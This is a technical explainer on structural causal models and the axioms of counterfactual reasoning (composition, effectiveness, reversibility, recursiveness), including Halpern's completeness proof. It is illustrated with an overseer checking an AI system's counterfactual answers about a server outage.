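# Why satisfying causal axioms cannot certify counterfactual answers as true

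## What is a counterfactual question, and what makes an answer to it true?

A counterfactual question asks what would have happened if some part of the past had gone differently. Courts ask such questions to assign liability, and engineers ask them after a system breaks. Nobody can observe the answer, because the past happened only one way. Researchers in causal inference, the study of how to reason about cause and effect, work out answers from causal models, which are sets of equations for how each quantity depends on the others. All causal models of a given class obey the same general laws, which logicians have written down as a short list of axioms. Checking answers against these axioms catches some false ones, but it cannot establish that an answer is true. The reason depends on what exactly makes a counterfactual answer true.

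Suppose a web service fails. According to the logs, engineers deployed a configuration change, the servers ran out of memory, and an outage followed. An overseer, the person who must decide whether to rely on an AI's answers, asks an AI system whether the outage would have happened without the change. If not, the engineers should withdraw the change; otherwise, the fault lies elsewhere and may cause another outage.

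Let X=1 mean that the engineers deployed the change, Y=1 that memory ran out, and Z=1 that there was an outage. For Y and Z, 0 means the opposite. X=0 has to stand for one definite alternative, so let it mean that the previous configuration stayed in place. The logs record X=1, Y=1 and Z=1. The overseer wants to know what value Z would have had if X had been 0.

The engineers could deploy the change again on a test machine, but that would show what the change does in general, and the overseer asked about that afternoon. Wang, Richardson and Robins (2025), in *Causal Inference*, borrow an example that shows the difference between these questions. Someone offers you $10,000 for calling a coin flip correctly, and you call heads and lose. Calling heads is as good a policy as calling tails, yet on that flip, calling tails would have made you $10,000 richer. Repeated trials can show that the two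 policies are equally good, but the $10,000 difference on that flip depends on how the coin landed.

### Causal models and interventions

A causal model is a set of variables, each with one equation that gives its value from the other variables and from background conditions. In *Axiomatizing Causal Reasoning*, Halpern calls the variables with equations endogenous and the background conditions, which the model takes as given, exogenous. A context is a particular set of values for the background conditions. In the outage case, the context covers the traffic that afternoon, the amount of memory in the servers and whatever led the team to deploy when it did.

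Let the correct model of the afternoon, with the context already filled in, be this:

- X := 1 (the team deployed the change)
- Y := X (memory ran out if and only if the change was live)
- Z := Y (the service went down if and only if memory ran out)

The overseer does not know that this is the correct model. We stipulate that it is, so that there is a fact that makes the AI's answers true or false.

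The sign ":=" comes from programming. Halpern and Pearl (2008), in *Causes and Explanations*, compare a causal equation to an assignment statement because it specifies how the variable on the left gets its value. The order of the variables therefore matters, whereas in algebra Y = X and X = Y are the same equation. Y := X means that the configuration determines what happens to memory, while X := Y would mean that the state of memory determines which configuration the team deployed.

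We answer the question with an intervention, which replaces a variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves all other equations as they are. Simply adding X=0 to the three equations would produce a contradiction, because the first equation sets X to 1. *Axioms of causal relevance* (Galles and Pearl, 1997) explains interventions with a logic circuit. Connecting the output of an OR gate to ground makes the output 0 whatever the inputs, because the ground wire now determines it instead of the gate. Every other component works as before. Halpern's example is a road accident involving a poorly maintained car. To find out whether the manufacturer is at fault, we set the variable for maintenance to "well maintained" and solve the remaining equations.

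A potential response is the value that a variable would take under an intervention. Galles and Pearl define the counterfactual phrase "the value that Y would have obtained, had X been x" as denoting exactly this. The potential response of Z to setting X to 0 is written Z[X=0], and one can work it out by hand:

1. Keep the context of that afternoon: same traffic, same servers.
2. Replace X := 1 by X := 0.
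3. The equation Y := X is untouched and now gives Y = 0. Memory holds out.
4. The equation Z := Y is untouched and gives Z = 0. There is no outage.

So Z[X=0] = 0, and the correct answer to the overseer is no: without the change, the outage would not have happened.

An intervention on a variable affects only that variable and whatever depends on it. Suppose a backup site had kept the service up, which is an intervention setting Z to 0. The equations for X and Y stay the same, so Y[Z=0] = 1 and memory still runs out. We therefore can't infer from the service staying up that memory was fine. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) gives the example of a gas grill on full, with the meat coming out well done. If an intervention sets the flame to low, the meat comes out rare, but the gas level doesn't change.

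The calculation gave a single answer because the variables can be put in an order, X then Y then Z, in which each depends only on earlier ones. A model with this property is recursive. It has no feedback, and for any context and any intervention its equations have exactly one solution, found by solving them in order. A model with feedback may not have a unique solution. If crashed requests trigger retries and retries cause more crashes, the equations might be "crashes if retries" and "retries if crashes". These have two solutions, one in which both happen and one in which neither does, so the model gives no single answer. Some models with feedback still have exactly one solution under every intervention, such as Halpern's two-variable example, X = Y and Y = −X. Halpern and Pearl consider the restriction to recursive models mild, since attaching times to events (retries at noon, crashes at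 one minute past) turns a loop into a sequence.

### Truth as the value in the correct model

An answer to a counterfactual question is true if the model that correctly describes the case gives that answer. If the three equations above correctly describe that afternoon, then "no, there would have been no outage" is true, even if the AI guessed it.

On this account, the mechanisms determine whether a counterfactual answer is true, whatever the records show. Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues (2021) take the same view in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference*. They treat the mechanisms as the ground truth and the data as traces the mechanisms leave, and they note that every counterfactual sentence in their formal language is either true or false in a fully specified model. In one of their examples, a drug helps patients who have a natural resistance to a disease and harms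 everyone else. The question is what fraction of the patients who died untreated would have lived if they had received the drug. No experiment can sample that quantity, because patients who have died cannot be brought back and treated, but a short calculation from the model's equations gives about 2 percent.

Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026) remark in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* that the true model of an environment is generally not visible to the agent acting in it. An overseer investigating last week's outage doesn't have the true equations either. On Halpern and Pearl's account, a claim about what caused what is true or false only relative to a model. They count this as a merit because it directs people to ask which model represents the case better, which lawyers and engineers dispute anyway.

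What "correctly describes" demands is less settled than the phrase suggests. McDonald, in *Causal Models and Metaphysics*, counts an interpreted model as accurate when everything it represents about its target really holds, and then shows that philosophers disagree about what the equations represent. For some, an equation stands for a causal influence or a lawlike regularity. For most, it stands for counterfactual dependencies, and here the definition of truth threatens to go in a circle. If Y := X is only shorthand for "without the change, memory would have held out", then the model is correct because the counterfactual is true, and one cannot turn round and explain the truth of the counterfactual by the correctness of the model. Something else has to supply the explanation. Halpern and Pearl avoid the circle by treating each equation as a mechanism that supports counterfactuals in the way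 a physical law does: Y := X describes how the software uses memory, and what would have happened under the old configuration follows from that. For judging the AI's answer the dispute matters less than one might expect. On either reading, a model in which memory would have held out and a model in which it would have run out anyway cannot both be right about the same afternoon. (Some writers go further and doubt that claims about unobservable outcomes are true or false at all.)

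The answer also depends on which possibilities the model allows for. McDonald's example is a railway with two tracks and one train. Whether "the left track is occupied" and "the right track is occupied" can be separate variables depends on whether there could have been a second train, and the description of the scene doesn't settle that. In *Causal Models and Causal Relativism*, McDonald argues that the existing understanding of accuracy is inadequate for reasons like this. Statisticians meet a practical version of the problem in studies of the effect of obesity on heart disease, where, as Wang and colleagues mention, the "treatment" is ill-defined. This is why X=0 had to mean that the previous configuration stayed in place. If it had meant only "not this change", it would also have covered afternoons when the team shipped some other change, perhaps a worse one, and the overseer's question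 would have had no single answer.

### A wrong model that fits the same afternoon

Suppose that the AI answers from a different model:

- X := 1
- Y := 1
- Z := Y

Only the second equation has changed. Here memory runs out whatever the configuration, as it would if a slow leak had been using up the servers' memory for days and was due to exhaust it that afternoon. The equations give X=1, Y=1, Z=1, which matches the logs. To answer the overseer's question, we replace X := 1 with X := 0. The second equation still gives Y = 1, and the third gives Z = 1, so under this model the outage would have happened anyway.

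| Quantity | Correct model | Wrong model |
|---|---|---|
| X, Y, Z with no intervention | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Y[X=0]: memory, without the change | 0 | 1 |
| Z[X=0]: outage, without the change | 0 | 1 |
| Z[Y=0]: outage, had memory held out | 0 | 0 |
| Z[X=0, Y=1]: outage, without the change but with memory exhausted | 1 | 1 |
| Y[Z=0]: memory, had the service stayed up | 1 | 1 |

The two models give different answers only to questions about what would have happened if the change had been removed and memory left alone, and nobody observed that case.

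The disagreement can also be described as being about the context. Let L be the leak, and write the second equation as "memory runs out if the change is live or there is a leak". This reduces to Y := X when L=0 and to Y := 1 when L=1. An AI could therefore understand the software perfectly and still give the wrong answer because it was wrong about whether there was a leak. The equations here have the context filled in, so the two cases count as two models.

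Pairs like this are familiar in the literature. The second part of *Causes and Explanations* describes two arsonists who each drop a match in a forest. In one model either match is enough to burn the forest, while in the other it takes both. The forest burns in both models, but if the first arsonist had not dropped a match, it would still have burned in the first model and not in the second.

### Agreement, fit and truth

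When an overseer sets out to check an AI's counterfactual answers, "are they right?" can mean several things, and they need separate tests.

One is whether the answers agree with each other. Suppose that the AI gives the following three:

- Without the change, memory would have held out: Y[X=0] = 0.
- Without the change, there would still have been an outage: Z[X=0] = 1.
- Without the change, and with someone making sure that memory held out, there would have been no outage: Z[X=0, Y=0] = 0.

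These answers cannot all be true. If memory would have held out by itself, then ensuring that it holds out changes nothing, so the last two answers must agree on whether the outage would have happened. The overseer can find this contradiction without opening a log file. The causal axioms state this kind of reasoning as exact rules. The answers a source gives to a collection of counterfactual questions about one case form an answer set. The set is coherent if it contradicts none of the axioms.

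Another is whether the answers fit the observed facts. If the AI claims that with the change in place the service would have stayed up, Z[X=1] = 0, the logs refute it, because the change was in place and the service went down. The principle at work is what Wang and colleagues call consistency: the outcome under the treatment that a person or system actually received is the outcome that one actually observed. (This is a different thing from the coherence of an answer set, though in everyday English either could go by the name.)

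Neither property implies the other. The three contradictory answers conflict with nothing in the logs, since they all concern an afternoon without the change. The refuted claim could belong to a coherent set of answers, such as the set given by X := 1, Y := X, Z := 0, which models a service that never goes down.

The overseer wants true answers. True answers are also consistent with each other and match what actually happened, because they all come from the correct model. But answers can have both of these properties and still be false, as the table's last column shows. Its entries agree with each other because they come from a single model, and its first row matches the logs. The overseer can check the answers against each other and against the records, find nothing wrong, and then leave the faulty change in place and send the engineers to look for a leak that does not exist.

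## What do the causal axioms require of a set of answers?

Halpern lists seven causal axioms, C0 to C6. C0 applies ordinary logic to counterfactual answers, so any statement that is true by the meanings of "and", "or" and "not" alone also holds for them. It is accompanied by a rule of inference that lets us conclude "B" from "A" and "if A, then B". The other six axioms concern potential responses.

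In the table, s stands for an intervention on any of the other variables, or on none. Y[s] can therefore be Y[X=0], Y[X=0, Z=1], or the value Y took without intervention, which we write as Y. The context stays the same throughout.

| Axiom | Formula | In words |
|---|---|---|
| Equality (C1) | If Y[s] = y, then Y[s] ≠ y′, for any other value y′ | A question has at most one answer |
| Definiteness (C2) | Y[s] = y for some y among the possible values of Y | A question has at least one answer |
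| Composition (C3) | If W[s] = w and Y[s] = y, then Y[s, W=w] = y | Fixing a variable at the value it would have had anyway changes nothing |
| Effectiveness (C4) | Y[s, Y=y] = y | A variable fixed at a value has that value |
| Reversibility (C5) | If Y[s, W=w] = y and W[s, Y=y] = w, then Y[s] = y | If fixing either of two values produces the other, both values hold without fixing either |
| Recursiveness (C6) | If X₀ affects X₁, X₁ affects X₂, and so on up to Xₖ, then Xₖ does not affect X₀ | Influence never runs in a circle |

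"W affects Y" means that for some s, fixing W as well changes Y, so that Y[s, W=w] differs from Y[s].

### Equality, definiteness and effectiveness

An AI breaks equality if it tells the overseer that the outage would have happened without the change, then says the opposite when the overseer rephrases the question. The other axioms depend on this rule. Composition, for example, can be used to derive a new answer from some of the AI's answers. If the AI actually gave a different answer, the two contradict each other only because of equality.

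An AI violates definiteness if it denies every possible value of a variable, for example by rejecting both "there would have been an outage" and "there would have been no outage". "I don't know" doesn't violate the axiom, because it describes the AI's knowledge rather than what would have happened. "It could have gone either way, even with every background condition exactly as it was" does violate it. Whether the axiom should exclude that answer depends on whether the mechanisms determine a single outcome. Halpern mentions that a coarse model might leave several values of a variable open even after all the others are set, and *Axiomatizations of causal reasoning under indeterministic causal laws* (Barbero, 2026) studies models with laws of that kind. Halpern includes the axiom only for variables with finitely many values, because it lists the values joined by "or" and an infinite list can't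 be written out.

Effectiveness requires that if a question supposes a variable has a certain value, the answer must give that variable the same value. Suppose the overseer asks what would have happened if memory had not run out one afternoon, and the AI replies that it would have run out anyway because of a leak. That answer is Y[Y=0] = 1, which no causal model allows. The AI may have meant that memory would have run out an hour later, which is sensible, but then the model needs a second variable for memory at the later time.

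### Composition

Suppose that the AI gives these three answers:

- Without the change, memory would still have run out: Y[X=0] = 1.
- Without the change, there would have been no outage: Z[X=0] = 0.
- With no change and with memory exhausted, there would have been an outage: Z[X=0, Y=1] = 1.

With X=0 as s, composition and the first two answers imply that Z[X=0, Y=1] = 0. The third answer gives 1, but under equality Z[X=0, Y=1] can't have both values. Any two of the three answers could be true together, so the overseer has to ask all three questions to find the contradiction.

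Composition holds because an intervention replaces only the equation for the variable it sets. If solving the equations with X fixed at 0 gives Y = 1, that solution still works after we replace the equation for Y with Y := 1, because it satisfies the new equation and the others haven't changed. If the new equations have only one solution, it must be the same as before.

Galles and Pearl stated the axiom in a form that works in both directions. *Team semantics for interventionist counterfactuals and causal dependence* (2017) gives their formula, written here as "if W[s] = w, then Y[s, W=w] = Y[s]". With this form, one can also infer "without the change, there would have been an outage" from the first and third answers above. Halpern (2011) points out in *From Causal Models To Counterfactual Structures* that the one-way version is enough when the other axioms are present. Definiteness gives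 Z[X=0] some value, composition gives Z[X=0, Y=1] the same value, and equality requires that value to be the 1 in the AI's third answer.

If s is empty, composition applies to the facts, so X = 1 and Z = 1 together imply Z[X=1] = 1. This is the consistency principle, under which the logs contradicted the answer "with the change in place, the service would have stayed up". The overseer can therefore add the logs to the answer set, as answers to questions with no intervention, and use the same axioms to check whether the AI's answers are consistent with the logs.

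*Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models* (2023) uses these two axioms to test image models that take a picture and return it as it would have been with some attribute changed. Effectiveness requires that a perfect detector, applied to the new picture, finds the requested attribute. Composition requires that "changing" an attribute to the value it already has returns the original picture.

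### Reversibility

Each of these two answers sounds reasonable:

- Had memory held out, there would have been no outage: Z[Y=0] = 0.
- Had there been no outage, memory would have held out: Y[Z=0] = 0.

By reversibility, the answers imply Y = 0, which means that memory held out that afternoon. According to the logs it ran out, so at least one of the answers is false. The second is false in the correct model, because an intervention that keeps the service up leaves memory as it was. People who give such an answer in ordinary English usually mean that a working service would have been evidence of healthy memory. That is a claim about what one could infer, but the overseer asked what an intervention would do.

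To see why the axiom holds, consider the state in which memory is fine and the service is up. According to the first answer, fixing memory at "fine" gives a working service, so this state satisfies the equation for the service. According to the second, the state also satisfies the equation for memory. It therefore solves both equations without any intervention, and if the model has only one solution, this is the state that actually occurred.

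This argument leaves out the other variables, which might take different values under the two interventions. Halpern's proof covers them by fixing memory and the service at the same time. The outcome of each separate intervention is a solution of the model with both fixed. That model has only one solution, so the two outcomes agree on every variable.

Reversibility fails when solutions are not unique. In the loop of crashes and retries, there would have been no crashes without retries and no retries without crashes, so reversibility implies that there were no crashes. But retries would have led to crashes, and crashes to retries, so reversibility also implies that there were crashes. Galles and Pearl exclude such systems from their definition of a causal model. In their view, a system with several equilibria depends on something the model leaves out, often the system's previous state.

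An experimenter can also use reversibility to derive new results. Galles and Pearl describe a researcher who has found that cage temperature has no effect on a rat's activity while diet is constant, and no effect on the rat's choice of diet while activity is constant. If the temperature changes, fixing the rat's current diet leaves its activity the same, and fixing its current activity leaves its diet the same. By reversibility, the rat would keep both at the new temperature even if neither were fixed. Temperature therefore has no effect on activity when neither is held constant, provided that "no effect" means no effect in any context and that the equations have unique solutions.

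The reversibility axiom must require W and Y to be different variables. Halpern noticed in 2011 that both Galles and Pearl's version and his own earlier one had left this restriction out. Without it, W and Y could both be memory. Effectiveness guarantees that if memory had held out, it would have held out, and reversibility would then imply that memory did hold out. The same reasoning would also imply that memory ran out. An overseer who programmed the axiom as originally printed would therefore reject every answer set, including the true one.

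### Recursiveness

Now suppose that the AI says:

- Without the change, memory would have held out: Y[X=0] = 0.
- Had memory held out, there would have been no outage: Z[Y=0] = 0.
- Had there been no outage, the team would not have deployed the change: X[Z=0] = 0.

The AI might give the third answer if it confused this outage with an earlier one that the change was supposed to fix. All three variables are 1 in the logs, so each answer implies that one variable affects another. According to the answers, the change affects memory, memory affects the outage, and the outage affects the change, which is a cycle that violates recursiveness.

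The other axioms do not rule out these three answers, because a model with feedback can give all three and still have exactly one solution under every intervention. Any such model is strange, because in it the outage would have happened even without the change. Otherwise, Z[X=0] = 0 and X[Z=0] = 0 would both be true, and reversibility would imply that the team never deployed the change, contradicting the fact that it did.

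The shortest cycle has two variables that affect each other, as in Halpern's model with the equations X = Y and Y = −X. Without an intervention, the model's only solution is X = 0 and Y = 0, but fixing X at 1 makes Y equal −1, and fixing Y at 1 makes X equal 1. The model satisfies every axiom up to and including reversibility but violates recursiveness.

Checking pairs of variables is not enough, as Halpern shows with a counterexample of three variables that can each be 0, 1 or 2. The variables can represent three services in a ring, where 0 means normal, 1 means overloaded and 2 means restarting. Halpern uses the same equation for each variable, under which a service restarts if the one before it is overloaded and otherwise runs normally.

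1. With no intervention, all three run normally. The equations never produce an overload, so nothing triggers a restart.
2. Overload the first service by intervention, and the second restarts. The first affects the second.
3. The third service keeps running normally, because the second is restarting, and only an overload would disturb the third. The first service never affects the third, whatever else we fix.
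4. By the same reasoning the second affects the third but not the first, and the third affects the first but not the second.

Within each pair of services, influence runs in only one direction, so every check of pairs passes. But the first service affects the second, the second affects the third, and the third affects the first, so no ordering puts each service after those it depends on. A ring of four services would pass every check of pairs and triples, and larger rings would pass checks of larger groups. The axiom therefore has to cover chains of every length. The overseer can check for circles by drawing an arrow for each "affects" in the answers and looking for a closed loop.

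Halpern's definition of "affects" covers all contexts, which makes the axiom stricter than it may appear. For example, if two servers switch from day to day which one is the primary and copies its state to the other, each affects the other on some day. The model is then not recursive, even though the order is clear on any given day. The answers about the outage all concern one afternoon, so they can't contain cycles of this kind.

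Recursiveness and composition together make reversibility redundant. Suppose that Y[s, W=w] = y and W[s, Y=y] = w. By recursiveness, W and Y do not both affect each other, which leaves two cases:

- If W does not affect Y, then fixing W made no difference to Y, so Y[s] = y.
- If Y does not affect W, then fixing Y made no difference to W, so W[s] = w. By composition, fixing W at w changes nothing, so Y[s] equals Y[s, W=w], which is y.

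Either way, Y[s] = y, as reversibility requires.

### Which models obey which list

For recursive models, the axioms are C0 to C4 and C6. For the wider class of models that have exactly one solution under every intervention, with or without feedback, they are C0 to C5. Halpern proved that each list is sound and complete for its class. Soundness means that the axioms hold in every model in the class. Completeness means that every statement true in all those models can be proved from the axioms. Equivalently, every coherent set of answers holds in some model in the class.

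Many papers, including *Measuring axiomatic soundness of counterfactual image models*, mention only composition, effectiveness and reversibility. Equality and definiteness are implicit in the notation, because writing Z[X=0] as a quantity with a value assumes that it has exactly one value.

Galles and Pearl introduced and named the three better-known axioms. In *An axiomatic characterization of causal counterfactuals* (1998), they showed that composition and effectiveness are complete for recursive models. The first of two qualifications in Halpern's account of that result is that Galles and Pearl assumed a fixed causal order, known in advance, and added an axiom that no variable affects an earlier one. This is stronger than recursiveness, which requires only that some order exists. Suppose the AI claims that the team would not have deployed the change if memory had not run out. An overseer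 who knows that deployment came first can reject the claim. Recursiveness alone is not enough to refute it, because it allows an order in which the state of memory prompted the deployment.

The other qualification is that Galles and Pearl's formal language could join answers with "and" but had no "or" and no "not". Definiteness needs "or" and equality needs "not", so the language could not express all of their axioms, and their proofs had to go outside it. Halpern found the theorem correct but, for this reason, unusual. He added the missing connectives, replaced the fixed order with recursiveness, and extended the result to models with feedback.

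Halpern also covered models that may have several solutions or none. In these models, a statement has to specify whether it concerns every solution or only some. In the loop of crashes and retries, the service has a definite state in each solution but not the same state in all of them, so definiteness in its original form fails. Halpern replaced it with a weaker version and had to adjust reversibility and composition too.

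In practice an overseer will have asked only some of the possible questions. This partial set of answers is coherent if one could fill in the missing answers without a contradiction. Halpern showed that checking this for recursive models is NP-complete when the number of variables can grow, so no known method is fast in every case. But if solutions are unique, the check can ignore any variable that the answers do not mention. If a system has 100 variables and the answers mention three, a model with those three is enough to check their coherence. The overseer can therefore check what the AI says about the change, the memory and the outage without modelling the rest of the data centre.

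## Why does some causal model lie behind every coherent set of answers?

Halpern proved that any set of answers satisfying all the axioms fits some system of equations, even though most of the axioms concern only two or three answers at a time. His Theorem 3.2 applies to a finite list of variables, each with at least two but finitely many possible values. It covers statements built with "and", "or" and "not" from claims of the form "in context u, Y[s] = y". For these statements, axioms C0 to C5 are sound and complete for models with unique solutions, and C0 to C4 with C6 are sound and complete for recursive models.

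Joining all the AI's answers with "and" gives one long statement, A. If the answers are coherent, there is no proof of "not A" from the axioms. But if there were no model in the class where all the answers were true together, "not A" would be true in every model, and by completeness it would have a proof. So all the answers are true together in at least one model.

Halpern's own argument runs in the other direction. He takes any coherent statement and builds a model in which it is true. Completeness then follows, because a statement that held in every model but had no proof would have a coherent negation, and the construction would produce a model of that negation. The construction is worth following in detail, since it turns a list of answers into a set of equations. Take a short list that blames memory for the outage and clears the change:

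- Without the change, memory would still have run out: Y[X=0] = 1.
- Without the change, there would still have been an outage: Z[X=0] = 1.
- Had memory held out, there would have been no outage: Z[Y=0] = 0.

The logs also record X = 1, Y = 1 and Z = 1. All of these concern one afternoon, so we can leave the context out of the notation. If the answers covered several afternoons, we would construct each afternoon's equations separately, and only recursiveness would connect them.

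### Filling in the missing answers

Three variables with two values each allow 27 questions of the form "What would this variable have been if we had fixed some or none of the others?" The AI's answers and the logs cover six of them. The first step of the proof extends this set of answers to cover all 27.

We can extend a coherent set of answers by going through every statement in the language in turn and adding each one that doesn't contradict what is already there. The result is a maximal consistent set, meaning that adding any other statement would create a contradiction. It contains exactly one value for each potential response. Two different values for Z[Y=1] would violate equality. If the set contained neither Z[Y=1] = 0 nor Z[Y=1] = 1, it would contain the negations of both because it is maximal, and that would violate definiteness.

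The axioms force some of the new answers. By composition, fixing any variable at the value it had in the logs changes nothing, so Z[Y=1] = 1 and X[Z=1] = 1, for example. Other answers are still open, such as whether the team would have deployed the change if memory had not run out, because a model in which the state of memory prompted the deployment also fits the six answers. Suppose that the extension orders the variables by time, with the deployment first, memory second and the outage last, and that no later variable affects an earlier one. This settles 26 of the 27 questions. The remaining question is whether the outage would have happened if the change had not been deployed and memory had not run out, Z[X=0, Y=0]. Either value is coherent, and we take it to be 0.

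### Reading off the equations

Halpern calls a potential response a complete term when the intervention fixes every variable except the one we ask about. Three two-valued variables have 12 complete terms. The complete terms for Z are the equation for Z written out as a table, and the proof defines each equation this way.

| Complete terms | Value | Where the value comes from |
|---|---|---|
| X[Y=1, Z=1] | 1 | the logs, by composition |
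| X[Y=0, Z=0], X[Y=0, Z=1], X[Y=1, Z=0] | 1 | the order: nothing later affects the deployment |
| Y[X=1, Z=1] | 1 | the logs, by composition |
| Y[X=0, Z=1] | 1 | the AI's first two answers, by composition |
| Y[X=0, Z=0], Y[X=1, Z=0] | 1 | the order: the outage does not affect memory |
| Z[X=1, Y=1] | 1 | the logs, by composition |
| Z[X=0, Y=1] | 1 | the AI's first two answers, by composition |
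| Z[X=1, Y=0] | 0 | the AI's third answer and X[Y=0] = 1, by composition |
| Z[X=0, Y=0] | 0 | the free choice |

The deployment is 1 whatever the others are, and so is memory. The outage has the same value as memory whether or not the change is there. In the usual notation:

- X := 1
- Y := 1
- Z := Y

This is the wrong model with the slow leak. The AI need not have used these equations, or any others, to produce its answers. Three answers, the logs, an assumed order and one free choice were enough to construct the equations.

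If we had set the last term to 1, the equation for Z would have been "outage if memory runs out or the change is missing". Under that equation, the previous configuration would have brought the service down by itself, but the model would still give the AI's three answers. The proof needs only one model, so we can choose any extension. The equations need not be simple or plausible, because any table that gives one value for each combination of the other variables counts as an equation.

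### Why the model returns every answer

The equations come from 12 of the answers. Halpern proves, by induction on the number of variables that an intervention leaves free, that solving the equations gives back the other 15.

If the intervention fixes the variable in question, the model and the answer set agree by effectiveness. If it leaves only one variable free, they agree because the answer is a complete term, which we built into the equations.

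When an intervention leaves two variables free, we have to prove that the answers satisfy the equations for both. According to the answers, memory and the outage would both be 1 under the intervention X=0, so we have to check the candidate solution X=0, Y=1, Z=1 against the equations for Y and Z.

1. Fix memory at 1 as well. By composition the outage is still 1, so Z[X=0, Y=1] = 1. This is a complete term, so the candidate satisfies the equation for Z.
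2. Fix the outage at 1 instead. By composition memory is still 1, so Y[X=0, Z=1] = 1, and the candidate satisfies the equation for Y.

The candidate satisfies both equations, so it is a solution. A similar argument works by induction when there are more free variables. Suppose we fix one of them, W, at the value the answers give it. By composition and effectiveness, the rest of the candidate stays the same. There is now one fewer free variable, so by the previous stage of the induction, the candidate satisfies every equation except perhaps the one for W, which the intervention replaced. Fixing a different free variable instead shows that the candidate satisfies W's equation too.

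This step would fail if the answers were incoherent. The earlier answers Y[X=0] = 1, Z[X=0] = 0 and Z[X=0, Y=1] = 1 violated composition. The last answer would go into the equation for Z, so the model would predict an outage without the change, although the AI had said there would be none.

We must also show that the solution is unique. Suppose that under some intervention s the answer set contains Z[s] = 0, but the equations also have a solution with Z = 1 and, for some other free variable, W = w. A solution remains a solution if we fix one of its variables at the value it already has, so this second solution also solves the model with W fixed at w and the model with Z fixed at 1. Each of these models has one fewer free variable, so by the previous stage it has only one solution, which agrees with the answer set. The answer set therefore contains both Z[s, W=w] = 1 and W[s, Z=1] = w. By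 reversibility, Z[s] = 1, which contradicts Z[s] = 0.

Reversibility therefore prevents the construction from producing a system with several equilibria, so no coherent answer set can yield the loop of crashes and retries.

The argument so far uses C0 to C5 and produces a model with one solution under every intervention. The axioms for recursive models replace C5 (reversibility) with C6 (recursiveness), but C6 and composition together imply reversibility, so the argument still holds. A recursive model also needs a causal order, which can be found by drawing an arrow from W to Y whenever the answers imply that W affects Y. Recursiveness prevents these arrows from forming a loop, so the variables, being finite in number, can be ordered so that every arrow points forward.

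The equations must respect this order too. If the equation for Y depended on a later variable W, two complete terms that differ only in the value of W would give Y different values. When W is left free and the other settings stay the same, Y has only one value, which can't equal both. At least one setting of W therefore changes Y, so W affects Y and an arrow would point backward. In the wrong model, the only arrow runs from memory to the outage, and the deployment can go anywhere in the order.

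In *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables*, Halpern and Peters (2021) let the order of the variables change with the context, so under their definition the two servers that swap roles from day to day count as free of feedback. They note that Halpern's completeness proof still holds for statements about a single context.

### Variables that nobody asked about

The overseer can leave unmentioned variables out of a coherence check. By Halpern's Theorem 4.2, a statement is true in some recursive model of the full system if and only if it is true in some recursive model containing only the variables it mentions. The same holds for models with unique solutions.

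We can extend the small model to the large one by giving every additional variable a constant equation and leaving the original equations unchanged. The wrong model then becomes a model of a whole data centre in which all the other quantities stay constant and influence nothing. This description is absurd, but it violates none of the axioms.

The other direction requires removing variables without changing any answer about those that remain. Suppose that the change increases the number of worker processes, N, and that the extra processes exhaust the memory. The equations are N := X and Y := N. If no answer mentions N, we can substitute the first equation into the second and get Y := X. With feedback, substitution may never end, so Halpern's new equation instead gives Y the value it has in the large model's unique solution when all the other mentioned variables are fixed and the unmentioned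 ones are left free. A single background variable replaces the background conditions, and its only values are the contexts that the answers mention.

The second direction means that the AI can't reconcile contradictory answers about the change, the memory and the outage by appealing to some further component of the system. If such a component reconciled them, we could absorb it in the same way, and the three variables alone would already have a suitable model. An overseer can test the answers further by asking about the number of worker processes, because N is then a mentioned variable and the new answers may conflict with the old ones.

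The theorem depends on the equations having a unique solution. Halpern gives an example with three variables, X, Y and Z, each equal to 1 exactly when the other two differ. If X is fixed at 0, the remaining equations become "Y equals Z" and "Z equals Y", which hold when both are 0 and when both are 1. So the statement "with X fixed at 0, Y is 0 in some solution and 1 in another" is true here, though it doesn't mention Z. No model with only X and Y can make it true, because the equation for Y gives exactly one value when X is 0. Unmentioned variables can therefore matter when solutions need not be unique. But if the full system is large enough, a model needs only one variable beyond those mentioned, with a value for every combination of their values. For statements about three two-valued variables, a system of seven two-valued variables is large enough.

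### Answers that are probabilities

An AI may well reply that, without the change, there would *probably* have been no outage. In a causal model, this probability comes from uncertainty about the context. Each context determines the answer to every counterfactual question, so the probability of an answer is the total probability of the contexts in which it is true.

Completeness also holds for answers of this kind. *Probabilistic Reasoning across the Causal Hierarchy* (Ibeling and Icard, 2020) gives axioms for a language that can compare sums and products of the probabilities of any combination of counterfactual claims. The axioms include basic laws of probability, 16 axioms for ordinary arithmetic and a probabilistic form of recursiveness. Another axiom assigns equal probabilities to claims that are equivalent in all recursive models, which is how the system includes composition and the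 other causal axioms.

For example, suppose that the AI gives these three answers:

- Without the change, memory would have held out, with probability 90 percent.
- Without the change and with memory held out, there would have been an outage, with probability 10 percent.
- Without the change, there would have been an outage, with probability 50 percent.

Without the change, an outage occurs either because memory runs out anyway, which has a probability of 10 percent, or because the service fails even though memory does not run out. By composition, Z[X=0, Y=0] = 1 in every context of the second kind, and the contexts where this equation holds have a total probability of 10 percent. The third figure therefore cannot exceed 20 percent, so the answers are incoherent.

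Ibeling and Icard build a model for any coherent set of answers by mixing deterministic models. A pattern is a full set of coherent answers about one context. For three two-valued variables in the order X, Y, Z, there are 128 patterns, since there are 2 possible equations for X, 4 for Y and 16 for Z. Each probability the AI states is a sum of the unknown probabilities of some patterns, so its answers form a system of equations and inequalities in these unknowns. By a theorem from algebra, if the system has no solution, an algebraic identity shows this, and the axioms are strong enough to turn that identity into a proof that the answers are contradictory. So if the answers are coherent, the system has a solution. The model has one background variable, whose values are the patterns with positive probability in that solution, and in each context it uses the equations of that context's pattern.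 For example, if an AI puts the chance of no outage at 70 percent, the model behind its answers might mix the correct equations, with weight 0.7, and the leak equations, with weight 0.3.

The mixture must be recursive as a whole, meaning that the causal arrows from all the patterns combined can't form a loop. An AI that is unsure whether the change exhausted the memory or a memory shortage prompted the change would naturally give both explanations some probability. Each explanation is coherent by itself, but these axioms don't allow a single set of answers to give both a positive probability.

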